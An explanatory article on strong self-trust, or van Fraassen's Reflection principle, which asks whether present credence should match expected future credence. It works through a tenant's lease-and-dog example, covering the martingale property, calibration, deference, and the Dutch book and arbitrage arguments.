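# Strong self-trust: whether knowing your future belief should fix your present belief

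## Degrees of belief about one's own later beliefs

Strong self-trust is a proposed rule of rational belief that relates a person's present confidence in a claim to her later confidence in it, after she has seen more or thought longer. Philosophers and statisticians have argued over the rule since the 1980s, mostly under another name. The dispute is part of epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, and of the foundations of probability.

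A tenant who wants a dog has read her long, muddled lease and is 60% sure that it allows her to keep one. She plans to spend the evening working out how the clauses fit together. A friend who knows the lease and how she reasons tells her that by tomorrow morning she will be 90% sure, but doesn't say whether she will be right. Should she already be 90% sure?

Suppose a tenant expects that tomorrow she will be 90% confident that her lease allows dogs. Whether she should be 90% confident now depends on how she expects to spend the evening. If she will spend several more hours thinking about the same lease, and she trusts her own reasoning, there seems to be little reason to wait until tomorrow to adopt that confidence. But if she plans to visit a dog shelter at six and suspects that she will fall in love with a spaniel, she can foresee that her 90% confidence may come from wishful thinking.

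In *Temporal coherence*, a talk on how a statistician's judgments should hang together over time, Goldstein asks the same question about preferences: if you know that tomorrow you will prefer one penalty to another, should you prefer it now? Today's preferences cannot bind tomorrow's, because you may discover or realize something unexpected in between. That reason for a mismatch no longer applies once you know what you will prefer tomorrow. The two preferences may still differ for another reason, as when Doctor Jekyll thinks he will judge worse as Mister Hyde, and Goldstein does not think that Jekyll contradicts himself. Goldstein proposes a modest principle, that if you are certain you will not strictly prefer B to A at some later time, you should not strictly prefer B to A today. He says this will often seem reasonable, but declines to call it a requirement of rationality.

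### Credences, and credences about credences

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The tenant's credence that the lease allows dogs is 0.6. On one common interpretation, this means she regards 60 cents as the fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the lease allows dogs and nothing otherwise. If X is the claim that the lease allows dogs, n is today and m is some later time, then P_n(X) is her credence in X today, 0.6, and P_m(X) is her credence in X at the later time, which her friend says will be 0.9.

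A conditional probability is a credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. It equals the credence that both are true divided by the credence in the supposition. If the tenant has credence 0.5 that the neighbour upstairs, who signed the same lease, keeps a dog (D), and credence 0.4 that the neighbour keeps a dog and the lease allows it, then P_n(X given D) is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If the tenant also has credence 0.2 that the neighbour has no dog and the lease allows one, then P_n(X given not-D) is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4.

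Conditional probabilities can also be expressed as betting prices. The tenant would pay 80 cents for a ticket on X if the seller promised to refund her should there turn out to be no dog upstairs. This "called off" price corresponds to P_n(X given D), the credence she has today in X on the supposition that there is a dog. Goldstein insists that it is not the same as the credence she will have if she finds out that there is a dog, and he sees no obvious relationship between the two. Strong self-trust is also about a conditional credence she holds today, but the supposition concerns her own future opinion.

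The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the credence that the quantity will take that value. E_n is the expected value according to P_n. Before the friend speaks, the tenant might think the evening's work is equally likely to leave her credence in X at 0.9 or at 0.3. Her expected credence for tomorrow, E_n(P_m(X)), is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, even though she is sure that her credence tomorrow will not be 0.6.

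In that last sum, her future credence is like tomorrow's temperature. It will have a definite value that she does not yet know, so she can have credences about what it will be. Troffaes and Goldstein, in *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions Without a Possibility Space*, develop a mathematical framework that treats future beliefs themselves as random quantities.

Some philosophers have been suspicious of probabilities of probabilities. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, replies with a market in tickets like the tenant's, where a ticket's price represents a credence. Tomorrow's price for the ticket on X is a fact about the world, so people can trade a second ticket today that pays $1 if the first one costs 90 cents tomorrow. Skyrms adds that the second kind of ticket may be less troublesome than the first, because people may never find out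 whether a given claim is true, but by tomorrow everyone in the market will know the first ticket's price.

### Learning a fact and thinking longer

The tenant's credence can change because she learns something. She meets a large dog coming downstairs with her neighbour, becomes certain of D, and raises her credence in X from 0.6 to 0.8, the value she had already assigned to X on the supposition of D. This is conditionalisation, in which someone who learns a fact takes as her new credences her old ones conditional on that fact. In the usual Bayesian account, this is how rational credences change.

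Her credence can also change through reasoning alone. She studies the lease and notices that clause 14 makes an exception to clause 3. Both clauses were already in front of her when her credence was 0.6, and she has learned no new fact about the world to conditionalise on.

The difference is sharper when the question is purely mathematical. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program it runs may still be unsure of the output, for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, and she can only find out how the coin fell by looking. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not done the calculation. In that case there is nothing to look at, and thinking should change her mind. This second kind of uncertainty,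 about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty. Most real questions, including the lease, involve both kinds.

Standard probability theory has no place for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, a person must be at least as confident of B as of A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who obeys the law must be at least as confident that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the denial, and their credence in a 7 must be zero. Either way, they must know the answer before calculating it. Garrabrant and colleagues report that people have recognised this difficulty at least since the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it in 1950.

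Yet some credences about uncalculated digits are plainly better than others. For a digit far along in pi, a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 looks right, since there are ten digits and no known reason to favour any of them. Somebody who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit was a 9 would be reasoning badly, even if the digit turned out to be a 9. One suggestion is to suspend the law about implication until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That removes the absurdity, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it does not settle which credences she should have before then.

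Trusting one's later opinion also looks most natural on logical questions. Suppose that someone with credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 leaves a reliable program running overnight to compute it. She expects to wake up certain whether it is a 7. It would be very odd for her to still think a 7 unlikely on the supposition that she will wake up certain of it, because by then she will have all the evidence she has now plus the finished calculation. The tenant's case is harder because an evening spent reading a lease is less reliable than such a program, and she will probably still be uncertain at the end of it.

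### Radical probabilism

Conditionalisation also fits badly with some ordinary experiences. The philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis held that there is "no probability without certainty", meaning that whenever a person's credences change, they must have become certain of some piece of evidence. Richard Jeffrey thought this too restrictive. Suppose the tenant has not met any dog, but through the ceiling she hears what might be a bark or something in the street. Her credence that the neighbour keeps a dog rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and stops there. Jeffrey's rule for such cases averages her credence in X given that the neighbour keeps a dog and her credence in X given that the neighbour doesn't, weighted by her new credences in those two possibilities. Her credence in X becomes 0.75 times 0.8 plus 0.25 times 0.4, which is 0.7.

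A follower of Lewis will say that she is surely certain of something, if only that she heard a noise of just that sort. Jeffrey held that the change need not be explained by any proposition she has learned for certain. Skyrms stresses that Jeffrey did not mean his rule to be the only alternative to conditionalisation. Jeffrey's wider position, which he named radical probabilism, is that credences may change rationally in many ways, including some that nobody can trace to a stated piece of evidence or reduce to a formula fixed in advance. Jeffrey was arguing about evidence and certainty, but his position fits the tenant at nine o'clock fairly well, because she has changed her mind for a good reason without making a new observation.

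Without some limit on this freedom, any sequence of opinions would count as rational. Conditionalisation provides a limit, because a person who plans to conditionalise cannot expect the evidence to raise or lower her credence on average. The tenant thinks that a dog upstairs is as likely as not. If she checks, her present credence of 0.6 will become either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, and the average of the two is 0.6. The radical probabilist, who drops the rule, loses this guarantee and has to find some other ground for saying how beliefs may be expected to move.

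Skyrms looks for that ground in prices. Suppose the tenant sells tickets on X for 60 cents today, and her price is certain to be at least 70 cents tomorrow. Anybody who knows this can buy from her now, sell back to her tomorrow, and make at least ten cents a ticket whether or not the lease allows dogs. So today's price for a single ticket must lie somewhere between the lowest and highest prices possible tomorrow. This argument applies whatever changes her credence, whether an evening of hard thought or a dog on the stairs. But the constraint is weak. It would allow her a credence of 0.6 even if she were nearly certain that it would rise to 0.9, as long as she might still end up at 0.6 or lower. The rest of the debate concerns much stricter rules.

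### How the condition got its names

Goldstein published an early version in 1983, in "The Prevision of a Prevision". "Prevision" is the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti's word for a person's expected value of some quantity, so the title means roughly "what one now expects to expect later". A year later the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended the condition in "Belief and the Will" and called it Reflection, the name most of the philosophical literature uses.

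Reflection is easily confused with a similar principle about present credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes this same-time version, on which my credence in a claim should now be 0.9 on the supposition that it is now 0.9. This follows from the laws of probability for anyone who knows exactly what her own credences are. Reflection, which concerns future credences, does not follow in the same way. A person's future credences may obey every law of probability even though her judgment has gone badly wrong in some other respect, as van Fraassen's critics have emphasized.

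From 1980 onwards, Skyrms worked on credences about credences and on how coherent beliefs develop over time. In a 2006 paper, he connected this work with Jeffrey's. He derived the condition without assuming a particular model of how beliefs change, though he did assume that people eventually find out the truth and settle their bets.

Garrabrant and colleagues, working from mathematical logic, list self-trust among the marks of good reasoning under logical uncertainty. By this they mean that someone thinking about a hard problem should expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones. They trace the idea to David Hilbert and the search for systems of logic that could be used to justify their own methods. Gödel, Kleene and Rosser showed in the 1930s that strong forms of this are impossible for systems of formal proof. Human mathematicians nonetheless rely on their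 own future reasoning most of the time and do fairly well by it, which is some reason to think that a probabilistic form might be possible. Garrabrant and colleagues construct reasoners, called logical inductors, that satisfy a condition somewhat weaker than van Fraassen's.

Abram Demski introduced the most recent label, "strong self-trust", in a 2020 essay that explained logical induction through Jeffrey's philosophy. The equation is the same one van Fraassen called Reflection: on the supposition that your later credence in a claim will be x, your credence in it now should be x, for any claim and any value of x.

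## What strong self-trust requires

In symbols, strong self-trust is the condition

P_n(X given that P_m(X) = y) = y

for every claim X and every value y that the later credence might take. The tenant satisfies it for y = 0.9 if, supposing that she will be 90% sure tomorrow morning that the lease allows dogs, she is 90% sure of it now. What she actually comes to think overnight makes no difference to whether she satisfies it this evening.

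One of Demski's two explanations of the equation is that if you knew your future belief, you would already hold it. This fits the example of the tenant whose friend tells her that she will be 90% sure by morning. If she believes the friend completely and conditionalises on the news, strong self-trust implies that she will immediately become 90% sure. But this only follows if she learns nothing else. If the friend laughs while telling her, for example, she may also suspect that she is about to misread clause 14.

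Demski's other explanation is that you regard X and your later credence in X as "perfectly correlated". This is wrong in the usual statistical sense of the term, but the idea behind it is sound.

Multiplying out the conditional probability shows that the tenant's credence that X is true and that she will have credence y in X must be y times her credence that she will have credence y. So she can never be more than 10% confident that "the lease allows dogs, and tomorrow I will be only 10% confident that it does". Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, compares this with a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Strong self-trust extends this oddity to beliefs one expects to have later.

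P_m(X) can stand for the credence a person plans to have, given whatever happens in between, or for the credence she is certain she will in fact have. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, distinguishes these readings and considers both reasonable. The tenant plans to spend the evening on the lease, but she may predict that she will go to the dog shelter and stop thinking clearly. Most of the hard cases for strong self-trust arise on the second reading, because people don't plan to stop thinking clearly.

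### Today's credence as an average

Suppose again that the tenant thinks she is equally likely to wake up with credence 0.9 or 0.3 that the lease allows dogs. She gives probability 0.5 to waking up with credence 0.9, and strong self-trust requires nine-tenths of that, or 0.45, to go to cases where the lease allows dogs. She gives the other 0.5 to waking up with credence 0.3, and three-tenths of that, or 0.15, must go to such cases. Her credence today that the lease allows dogs is therefore 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, the average of the two credences she might have tomorrow.

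The general derivation has the same two steps. For anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability, P_n(X) is the sum, over all the values y, of

P_n(P_m(X) = y) × P_n(X given that P_m(X) = y).

Strong self-trust allows us to replace the second factor with y. The sum is then each possible future credence multiplied by its present probability, which is the definition of E_n(P_m(X)). So

P_n(X) = E_n(P_m(X)).

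This is the martingale property, named after the mathematician's term for a sequence of fair gambles. (Huttegger gives the name to the stronger, conditional equation, so the two uses need keeping apart.)

The derivation assumes that the tenant is sure to have some precise credence tomorrow. If she might have only a vague opinion, or none, the values of y do not cover every case and the sum may be less than P_n(X). Van Fraassen states this assumption when he derives the average.

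Under the martingale property, she can still expect her credence to rise, as long as a small chance of a large fall balances the likely small rise. At 0.6, for example, she can be 90% sure that it will rise to 0.65 if she thinks that it will otherwise fall to 0.15. The constraint is stricter near certainty. Van Fraassen imagines having just read a convincing article and being 98% sure that croissants are healthy, while knowing that he often changes his mind about such things. If his credence is really 0.98, the martingale property allows at most a 4% chance that it will later be 0.5 or lower. Even if it rose to 1 in every other case, a larger chance of such a fall would pull the average below 0.98. Someone who thinks the chance of such a fall is more than 4% is too confident now, unless, as van Fraassen suggests, his later opinion will often be vague.

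The range condition that Skyrms drew from ticket prices is weaker still. Anyone who satisfies the martingale property also satisfies the range condition, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged. But a tenant who is at 0.5 now and expects to be at 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability satisfies the range condition, since 0.5 lies between the two, and violates the martingale property, which requires 0.6. Van Fraassen adopted a version of the range condition in 1995 as his General Reflection Principle, partly because it also covers people whose opinions are not exact numbers, such as a forecaster who thinks rain is between two and three times as likely as not.

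### Right on average, but reacting to noise

The martingale property does not in turn imply strong self-trust. The tenant's other question is whether the neighbour upstairs keeps a dog. Her credence that there is a dog is 0.5, and tonight she will listen for one. She thinks she has an 80% chance of hearing a bark if there is a dog, and a 20% chance of hearing one from the street if there isn't. Conditionalising on a bark will take her credence to 0.8 and on silence to 0.2, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Strong self-trust holds in this case, because on the supposition that she will wake up with a credence of 0.8, there is an 80% chance of a dog.

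Now suppose that the ceiling is too thick for any bark to reach her. At night she hears the heating pipes instead, which bang on about half of all nights. She knows from experience that at three in the morning she always mistakes the banging for a dog and ends up with a credence of 0.8 that there is one, and that after a quiet night she ends up at 0.2. Her expected credence is still 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which equals her present credence, so the martingale property holds. But the pipes have nothing to do with the dog, so if she supposes that she will end up at 0.8, her credence in a dog is still 0.5.

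A person's expected future credence can match her current credence even if she updates in the wrong direction. Suppose a dog upstairs would keep the neighbourhood strays away, so the tenant is more likely to hear barking if her neighbour has no dog. At night she forgets this. If she hears barking, she raises her credence that there is a dog upstairs to 0.8, although the chance is then only 0.2. If she hears nothing, she lowers it to 0.2, although the chance is then 0.8. Her expected credence is again 0.5.

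Expected squared error is one way to measure the difference. The error is the squared distance between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the tenant keeps her credence at 0.5, her error is 0.25 whether or not there is a dog. If she listens for real barks and ends up at 0.8, she has an 80% chance of an error of 0.04 and a 20% chance of an error of 0.64, which averages 0.16. The average is the same if she ends up at 0.2. With the pipes, the two errors are equally likely, so the average is 0.34, and she would do better to ignore her morning opinion and stay at 0.5. When she gets things backwards, the average rises to 0.52.

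She can see what the average leaves out here by applying the martingale property to a more complicated claim: "There is a dog upstairs, and tomorrow my credence that there is one will be 0.8." If she will know tomorrow what her own credence is, her credence in this combined claim will be 0.8 on the mornings when she wakes up at 0.8 and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.4. In the case of the pipes, however, her credence in the combined claim today is half of a half, or 0.25. So the martingale property holds for the simple claim about the dog but fails for the combined one. If it held for every such combination, strong self-trust would follow, because dividing by the probability of waking up at 0.8 gives back the conditional equation.

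Van Fraassen gets the same result from the range condition alone, by applying it to expected values as well as credences. A gamble wins the tenant 20 cents if there is a dog and loses her 80 cents if there isn't, but it is void unless she wakes up 80% sure of a dog. If she does, she will consider it fair, so its expected value tomorrow will be zero whether or not it is void. Since zero is the only possible value tomorrow, by the range condition its expected value today must be zero too. That requires her to be 80% sure of a dog on the supposition that she will wake up 80% sure. This argument also assumes that she will know tomorrow what her own credence is.

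### Correlation and calibration

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. To get the covariance, one multiplies each quantity's difference from its own average by the other's, then averages the products.

When the tenant listens for real barks, she trusts her future credence completely, even though its correlation with the truth value of "there is a dog" is only 0.6. The truth value is always 0.5 away from its average, and her credence tomorrow will be 0.3 away from its average. With probability 0.8, both are above or both are below their averages, and the product of the deviations is 0.15. With probability 0.2, one is above and the other below, and the product is −0.15. The covariance is therefore 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09, and dividing it by 0.5 × 0.3 gives the correlation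 of 0.6.

This holds more generally. Under strong self-trust, the truth value of X is on average y whenever the later credence P_m(X) is y, so replacing the truth value with the later credence does not change the covariance with P_m(X). Since the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, that covariance equals the variance of P_m(X), and the correlation is the standard deviation of P_m(X) divided by that of the truth value. If the tenant is not already certain about X, the correlation is 1 only if she is sure that she will wake up with a credence of 0 or 1 in X and be right.

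Perfect correlation isn't enough for strong self-trust either. Suppose the tenant will meet her neighbour and learn for sure whether there is a dog, but is so timid about changing her mind that her credence will only move to 0.6 if there is one and 0.4 if there isn't. Her later credence correlates perfectly with the truth. But if she supposes today that it will be 0.6, she should be certain on that supposition that there is a dog, so strong self-trust fails. Correlation also doesn't reveal overconfidence. If she hears real barks but overreacts, moving to 0.9 or 0.1 when the evidence supports only 0.8 or 0.2, the correlation is 0.6, the same as when she weighed the barks correctly.

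In all five cases her credence is 0.5 today and her expected credence for tomorrow is also 0.5:

| What she does overnight | Credence tomorrow | Credence in a dog today, supposing the higher value | Correlation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs real barks correctly | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Overreacts to real barks | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Learns the truth but is too timid | 0.6 or 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
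| Mistakes pipes for a dog | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Reads the barks backwards | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.52 |

She can take tomorrow's credence at face value only in the first row. The timid tenant's expected error is just as low, but somebody who knew her well could do much better by translating her 0.6 into 1 and her 0.4 into 0. Huttegger shows that the present credence conditional on a future credence has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate calculated from that future credence alone. Strong self-trust therefore holds when the agent now judges that no such translation would make her future credence more accurate.

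Demski explains "perfectly correlated" by adding that you would come to have high confidence in X only if X were very probably true, and low confidence only if it were very probably false. This is closer to calibration. A person is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the claims in which she has credence 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other credence. Someone who satisfies strong self-trust expects her future self to be calibrated in this sense.

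Strong self-trust requires the tenant's credence today to match her supposed future credence on each claim, not just on average. She might think that half the claims she will believe to degree 0.8 tomorrow will be about dogs and half about leases. If she expects 90% of the dog claims and 70% of the lease claims to be true, she expects 80% to be true overall, which matches her future credence. But on the supposition that she will be 80% sure of a claim about her lease, her credence in that claim today is 0.7, so she violates strong self-trust.

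A tenant can expect to be calibrated without being calibrated. If she trusts her horoscope, she may satisfy the equation for everything she expects it to make her believe. Calibration alone also doesn't make an opinion informative. Van Fraassen gives the example of a weather forecaster, whom we want to be right but also to commit himself often enough to be useful. If the tenant expects to learn nothing overnight and to wake up at 0.5, she satisfies strong self-trust without expecting any improvement. Under strong self-trust, the squared error she expects tomorrow equals the squared error she expects today minus the variance of her future credence, so she can never expect to become less accurate. Her expected error tomorrow is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 if she listens for real barks, and 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 if she sleeps through the night.

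### One claim, or everything she will believe

When the tenant considers whether there is a dog upstairs, strong self-trust has her suppose only what credence she will have in that one claim. A more demanding version has her suppose everything she will believe. If Q is a complete set of credences, one for every claim, this version requires

P_n(X given that P_m = Q) = Q(X).

Trust in other people, such as doctors or weather forecasters, takes the same two forms. In *Local and global deference* (2023), Dmitri Gallow calls trust in an expert's credence in a single claim "local deference" and trust in the expert's whole set of credences "global deference".

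Global deference implies local deference. Many complete sets of credences include a credence of 0.9 in X. If, for each of these sets, the tenant is 90% sure of X supposing that it will be hers, she is also 90% sure of X supposing only that one of them will be hers.

The reverse fails, as Haim Gaifman showed in 1988 with cases like the following. The neighbour's dog is in the kitchen, the hall or the study, and the tenant has credence 1/3 in each. If the dog is in the kitchen, she will wake up with her credence split evenly between the kitchen and the hall. If it is in the hall, she will split her credence between the hall and the study, and if it is in the study, between the study and the kitchen. So she will have credence 0.5 that the dog is in the kitchen if it is in the kitchen or the study, and credence 0 if it is in the hall. On the supposition that she will have credence 0.5, the kitchen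 and the study are equally likely, so her credence today in the kitchen, on that supposition, is 0.5, as local deference requires. The same holds for the other claims about where the dog is.

But global deference fails when she considers all of tomorrow's credences together. If she supposes that they will be 0.5 for the kitchen, 0.5 for the hall and 0 for the study, she can infer that the dog is in the kitchen, because only then will she have that combination. So on this supposition, her credence in the kitchen should be 1 today, even though it will be 0.5 tomorrow.

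The example works only if she won't know her own credences tomorrow. If she knew them, she could work out that the dog was in the kitchen and would no longer be at 0.5. For someone who will know her own credences, the two forms of deference are equivalent, as long as the local form also covers claims about those credences. Robert Stalnaker conjectured that Gaifman's example was a contrived loophole. Gallow's theorems largely support this, since they specify exactly when the two norms differ, and in a reasonable sense Gaifman's example is the only such case. Uncertainty about one's own credences causes more serious problems elsewhere and has led some philosophers to replace the equation with inequalities.

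### Future credences with probability zero

If the tenant is certain that she will wake up with a credence in X of either 0.9 or 0.3, then she gives zero probability to waking up with a credence of 0.7, and calculating her credence in X conditional on 0.7 would mean dividing by zero. The strong self-trust equation must therefore be restricted to values of y for which P_n(P_m(X) = y) is greater than zero. Skyrms and van Fraassen both attach a proviso of this kind to their derivations.

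The proviso is harmless if there are only finitely many credences she might have, but it causes trouble if her credence might be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same length. The probability that it will be between 0.7 and 0.9 is then 0.2, but the probability that it will be exactly 0.8, or any other exact value, is zero. With the proviso in place, the equation therefore applies to no value. She would satisfy strong self-trust however little she trusted herself, even if the banging of the pipes settled her opinion.

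For such cases, Huttegger requires that, with probability 1, the future credence equal the present conditional probability of X given that future credence. A single function gives this conditional probability for all the values at once, because it can't be a simple fraction for each value. The function is defined by the requirement that it give the right answers over every range of values with positive probability. For the tenant, her credence in X, supposing that tomorrow's credence will fall within some range, must equal the average credence she expects to have within that range.

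If every value between 0.7 and 0.9 is equally likely, that average is 0.8, so she must now be 80% sure on the supposition that she will wake up in that range. If she thinks the lower part of the range is more likely, the required figure drops toward 0.7. A tenant at the mercy of the pipes fails the test because she is only 50% sure on the same supposition. The range can be as narrow as one likes, say from 0.79 to 0.81 or from 0.799 to 0.801, and as it narrows around 0.8 the required credence approaches 0.8.

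The words "with probability 1" allow exceptions at individual values, provided that the exceptions together have probability zero. For instance, the function could have the wrong value at exactly 0.8 without changing the average over any range. If her credence can take only finitely many values, each value with positive probability counts as a range of its own, and Huttegger's version reduces to the original equation.

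## Arguments that a rational agent must satisfy it

### Planning to conditionalise

Someone satisfies strong self-trust if she is certain that she will learn one of a known set of facts and respond by conditionalising. Suppose a patient is about to take a test for an illness that 10% of people like her have. The test is positive for 90% of those who are ill and for 20% of those who are not. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of these test positive. Of the 900 who are healthy, 180 test positive. So 270 patients test positive, and 90 of them, or one in three, are ill. Of the 730 who test negative, 10 are ill, or about 1.4%.

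If the patient plans to conditionalise on her result, she has credence 0.27 that her credence in being ill will end up at 1/3, and credence 0.73 that it will end up at about 0.0137. If she supposes that it will end up at 1/3, she can infer that the result will be positive, and her credence in the illness given a positive result is already 1/3. The same reasoning applies to the negative result. Her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, also average to her present credence of 0.1, since 0.27 × 1/3 + 0.73 × 0.0137 ≈ 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1.

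The general proof takes a few lines. Let E_1, E_2 and so on be the facts she might learn, exactly one of which is true. Pick a value y, collect every E_i for which P_n(X given E_i) = y, and let G be the claim that one of these is true. Since she is certain that she will conditionalise on the true E_i, she is certain that P_m(X) will be y if and only if G is true. For each E_i in the collection, P_n(X and E_i) = y × P_n(E_i). Adding these up gives P_n(X and G) = y × P_n(G), and if P_n(G) is above zero we can divide by it:

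P_n(X given P_m(X) = y) = P_n(X given G) = y.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a proof along these lines and states its assumptions. The patient must be certain that anything she becomes certain of will be true, and that her credence after each result will equal her current credence conditional on that result. She must also know her current conditional credences, or she could not work out which result would take her to 1/3. The proof allows her to doubt the laboratory, because she can include its mistakes in the error rates. But it no longer applies if she doubts herself, for example if she thinks she might panic at a positive result and become 90% sure that she is ill.

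It also doesn't apply to the tenant who plans to spend the evening studying her lease, because she has no list of the things she might notice in it, with a credence ready for each. To make that list, she would more or less have to do the evening's thinking first.

### Three bets and a sure loss

Van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection applies to her too, because it makes no assumption about why her credence changes. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee her a loss.

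Suppose the tenant thinks she is too cautious in the mornings. She has credence 0.5 that she will wake up 70% sure that there is a dog upstairs. But on the supposition that she will, she is 90% sure now that there is one, where strong self-trust would have her be 70% sure. A bookmaker can exploit this with three bets:

1. Tonight he sells her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if there is a dog. If she wakes up with any credence other than 0.7, he calls off the bet and refunds her. Her conditional credence of 0.9 makes this a fair price.
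2. Tonight they also make a side bet. He will pay her 10 cents if she wakes up at 0.7, and she will pay him 10 cents if she doesn't. She considers this fair because she thinks the two are equally likely.
3. Tomorrow, if she has woken up at 0.7, he offers to buy the ticket back for 70 cents, which she will then consider fair.

Her gains and losses, in cents, are as follows:

| | Wakes up at 0.7, dog | Wakes up at 0.7, no dog | Wakes up at another credence |
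|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off ticket | +10 | −90 | 0 |
| Resale at 70 cents | −30 | +70 | 0 |
| Side bet | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Without the side bet, she would lose 20 cents if she woke up at 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The side bet spreads that loss over both cases. In general, the sure loss is the gap between the two credences multiplied by the probability of the supposition, here 0.2 × 0.5. If her conditional credence were below 0.7, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet. As Briggs notes, the argument assumes that her conditional credence is well defined, that she gives a nonzero probability to waking up at 0.7, and that she will still have a definite credence tomorrow.

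In the argument for Reflection, the bookmaker only needs to know the tenant's prices tonight and, when tomorrow comes, her prices then. He doesn't need to know whether there is a dog, and he doesn't have to predict her credence tomorrow, because it is part of the terms of the bet. The well-known Dutch book for conditionalisation exploits a difference between someone's credence in X given some fact and the credence she would adopt on learning that fact, so the bookmaker has to know in advance how she would respond. Demski considers this a serious flaw, since a bookmaker who knows something that his customer doesn't can take money from anybody.

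### A simpler book for the average

Demski also gives a simpler betting argument, though only for the martingale property. Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that her lease allows dogs, but her expected credence for tomorrow is 50%. The bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the lease allows dogs. He also pays her 50 cents for a note that obliges her to pay him, tomorrow, one cent for each percentage point of her credence at that time. The next day, he buys the ticket back at a price equal to her new credence. If that is 80%, she pays him 80 cents on the note and he pays her 80 cents for the ticket. These two payments cancel whatever her new credence is, so she loses 10 cents overall. If she expected her credence to rise, he would buy the ticket and sell the note instead.

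One attraction of this argument is that nobody has to find out what the lease allows. But it only requires today's price to equal the average of tomorrow's prices. The tenant who mistakes the heating pipes for a dog satisfies this martingale property, so the ticket and the note both cost 50 cents and the bookmaker makes nothing. She does lose money on the three bets. There is a 0.5 probability that she will wake up with credence 0.8 in a dog, but her credence tonight in a dog, given that she wakes up that way, is only 0.5, so she loses (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.5 dollars, or 15 cents.

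The bookmaker can extend Demski's method to exploit her too, by using a ticket on the combined claim that there is a dog and that she will wake up with a credence of 0.8. The martingale property fails for that claim by 0.15, so he again gains 15 cents, provided that tomorrow she will know her own credence. Demski does not try to prove the stronger condition and refers readers to Skyrms's 2006 paper.

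### A market without stated evidence

Skyrms begins with arbitrage, meaning trades that bring in money today and cannot cost anything tomorrow. Suppose that today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange she doesn't own yet, promising to deliver it tomorrow, then buy two apples and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow she can sell the apples for at least $2, which more than covers the orange she owes. According to a basic theorem of finance, such a profit is impossible only if today's price list is a sum of tomorrow's possible price lists, each multiplied by a number that is zero or greater.

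Skyrms then applies the theorem to tickets on claims. He assumes that anyone can trade any quantity at the posted prices, and that people eventually learn the truth about everything and settle all their bets, "perhaps on Judgment Day". These assumptions guarantee that the prices obey the laws of probability. He assumes nothing about what makes the prices change between today and tomorrow.

What he proves is that prices that allow no arbitrage satisfy strong self-trust, with the usual proviso about probability zero. The proof needs only two tickets. For a future credence of 0.7, they are:

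- Ticket A, which pays $1 if X is true and tomorrow's price for X is 70 cents.
- Ticket B, which pays $1 if tomorrow's price for X is 70 cents, whether or not X is true.

If tomorrow's price for X is 70 cents, B will be worth $1. A will be worth 70 cents, because it will then pay out if X is true, and X will cost 70 cents. If tomorrow's price is anything else, both tickets will be worthless. Either way, A will be worth seven-tenths as much as B tomorrow, so it must cost seven-tenths as much today. Today's price of A divided by today's price of B is the conditional credence that appears in the equation, so that credence is 0.7.

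The overcautious tenant would price B at 50 cents and A at 45. A trader could sell her one A for 45 cents and buy seven-tenths of a B from her for 35. Tomorrow their debts to each other will be worth the same, so he keeps the 10-cent difference, the same profit the bookmaker made with three bets.

So the condition applies to someone who can't say what changed her mind as well as to the patient with a test result. Skyrms points out that, in a sense, such a person still conditionalises. If the tenant satisfies strong self-trust and wakes up 80% sure of a dog, she now has the credence she had last night on the supposition that she would wake up 80% sure. She has conditionalised on a claim about her own opinion, whereas Lewis wanted every change of mind to rest on certain evidence from the senses.

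Skyrms's argument also applies to agents who follow Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose the tenant becomes more confident that there is a dog whatever she hears through the ceiling, and then uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust her other credences. She follows the rule every night, but she can foresee that her credence will rise, so a trader can profit from her. Skyrms extends the argument to an endless series of days and finds that an agent's credences must form a martingale over the whole series. Given a further technical assumption about infinite sets of bets, they must also converge.

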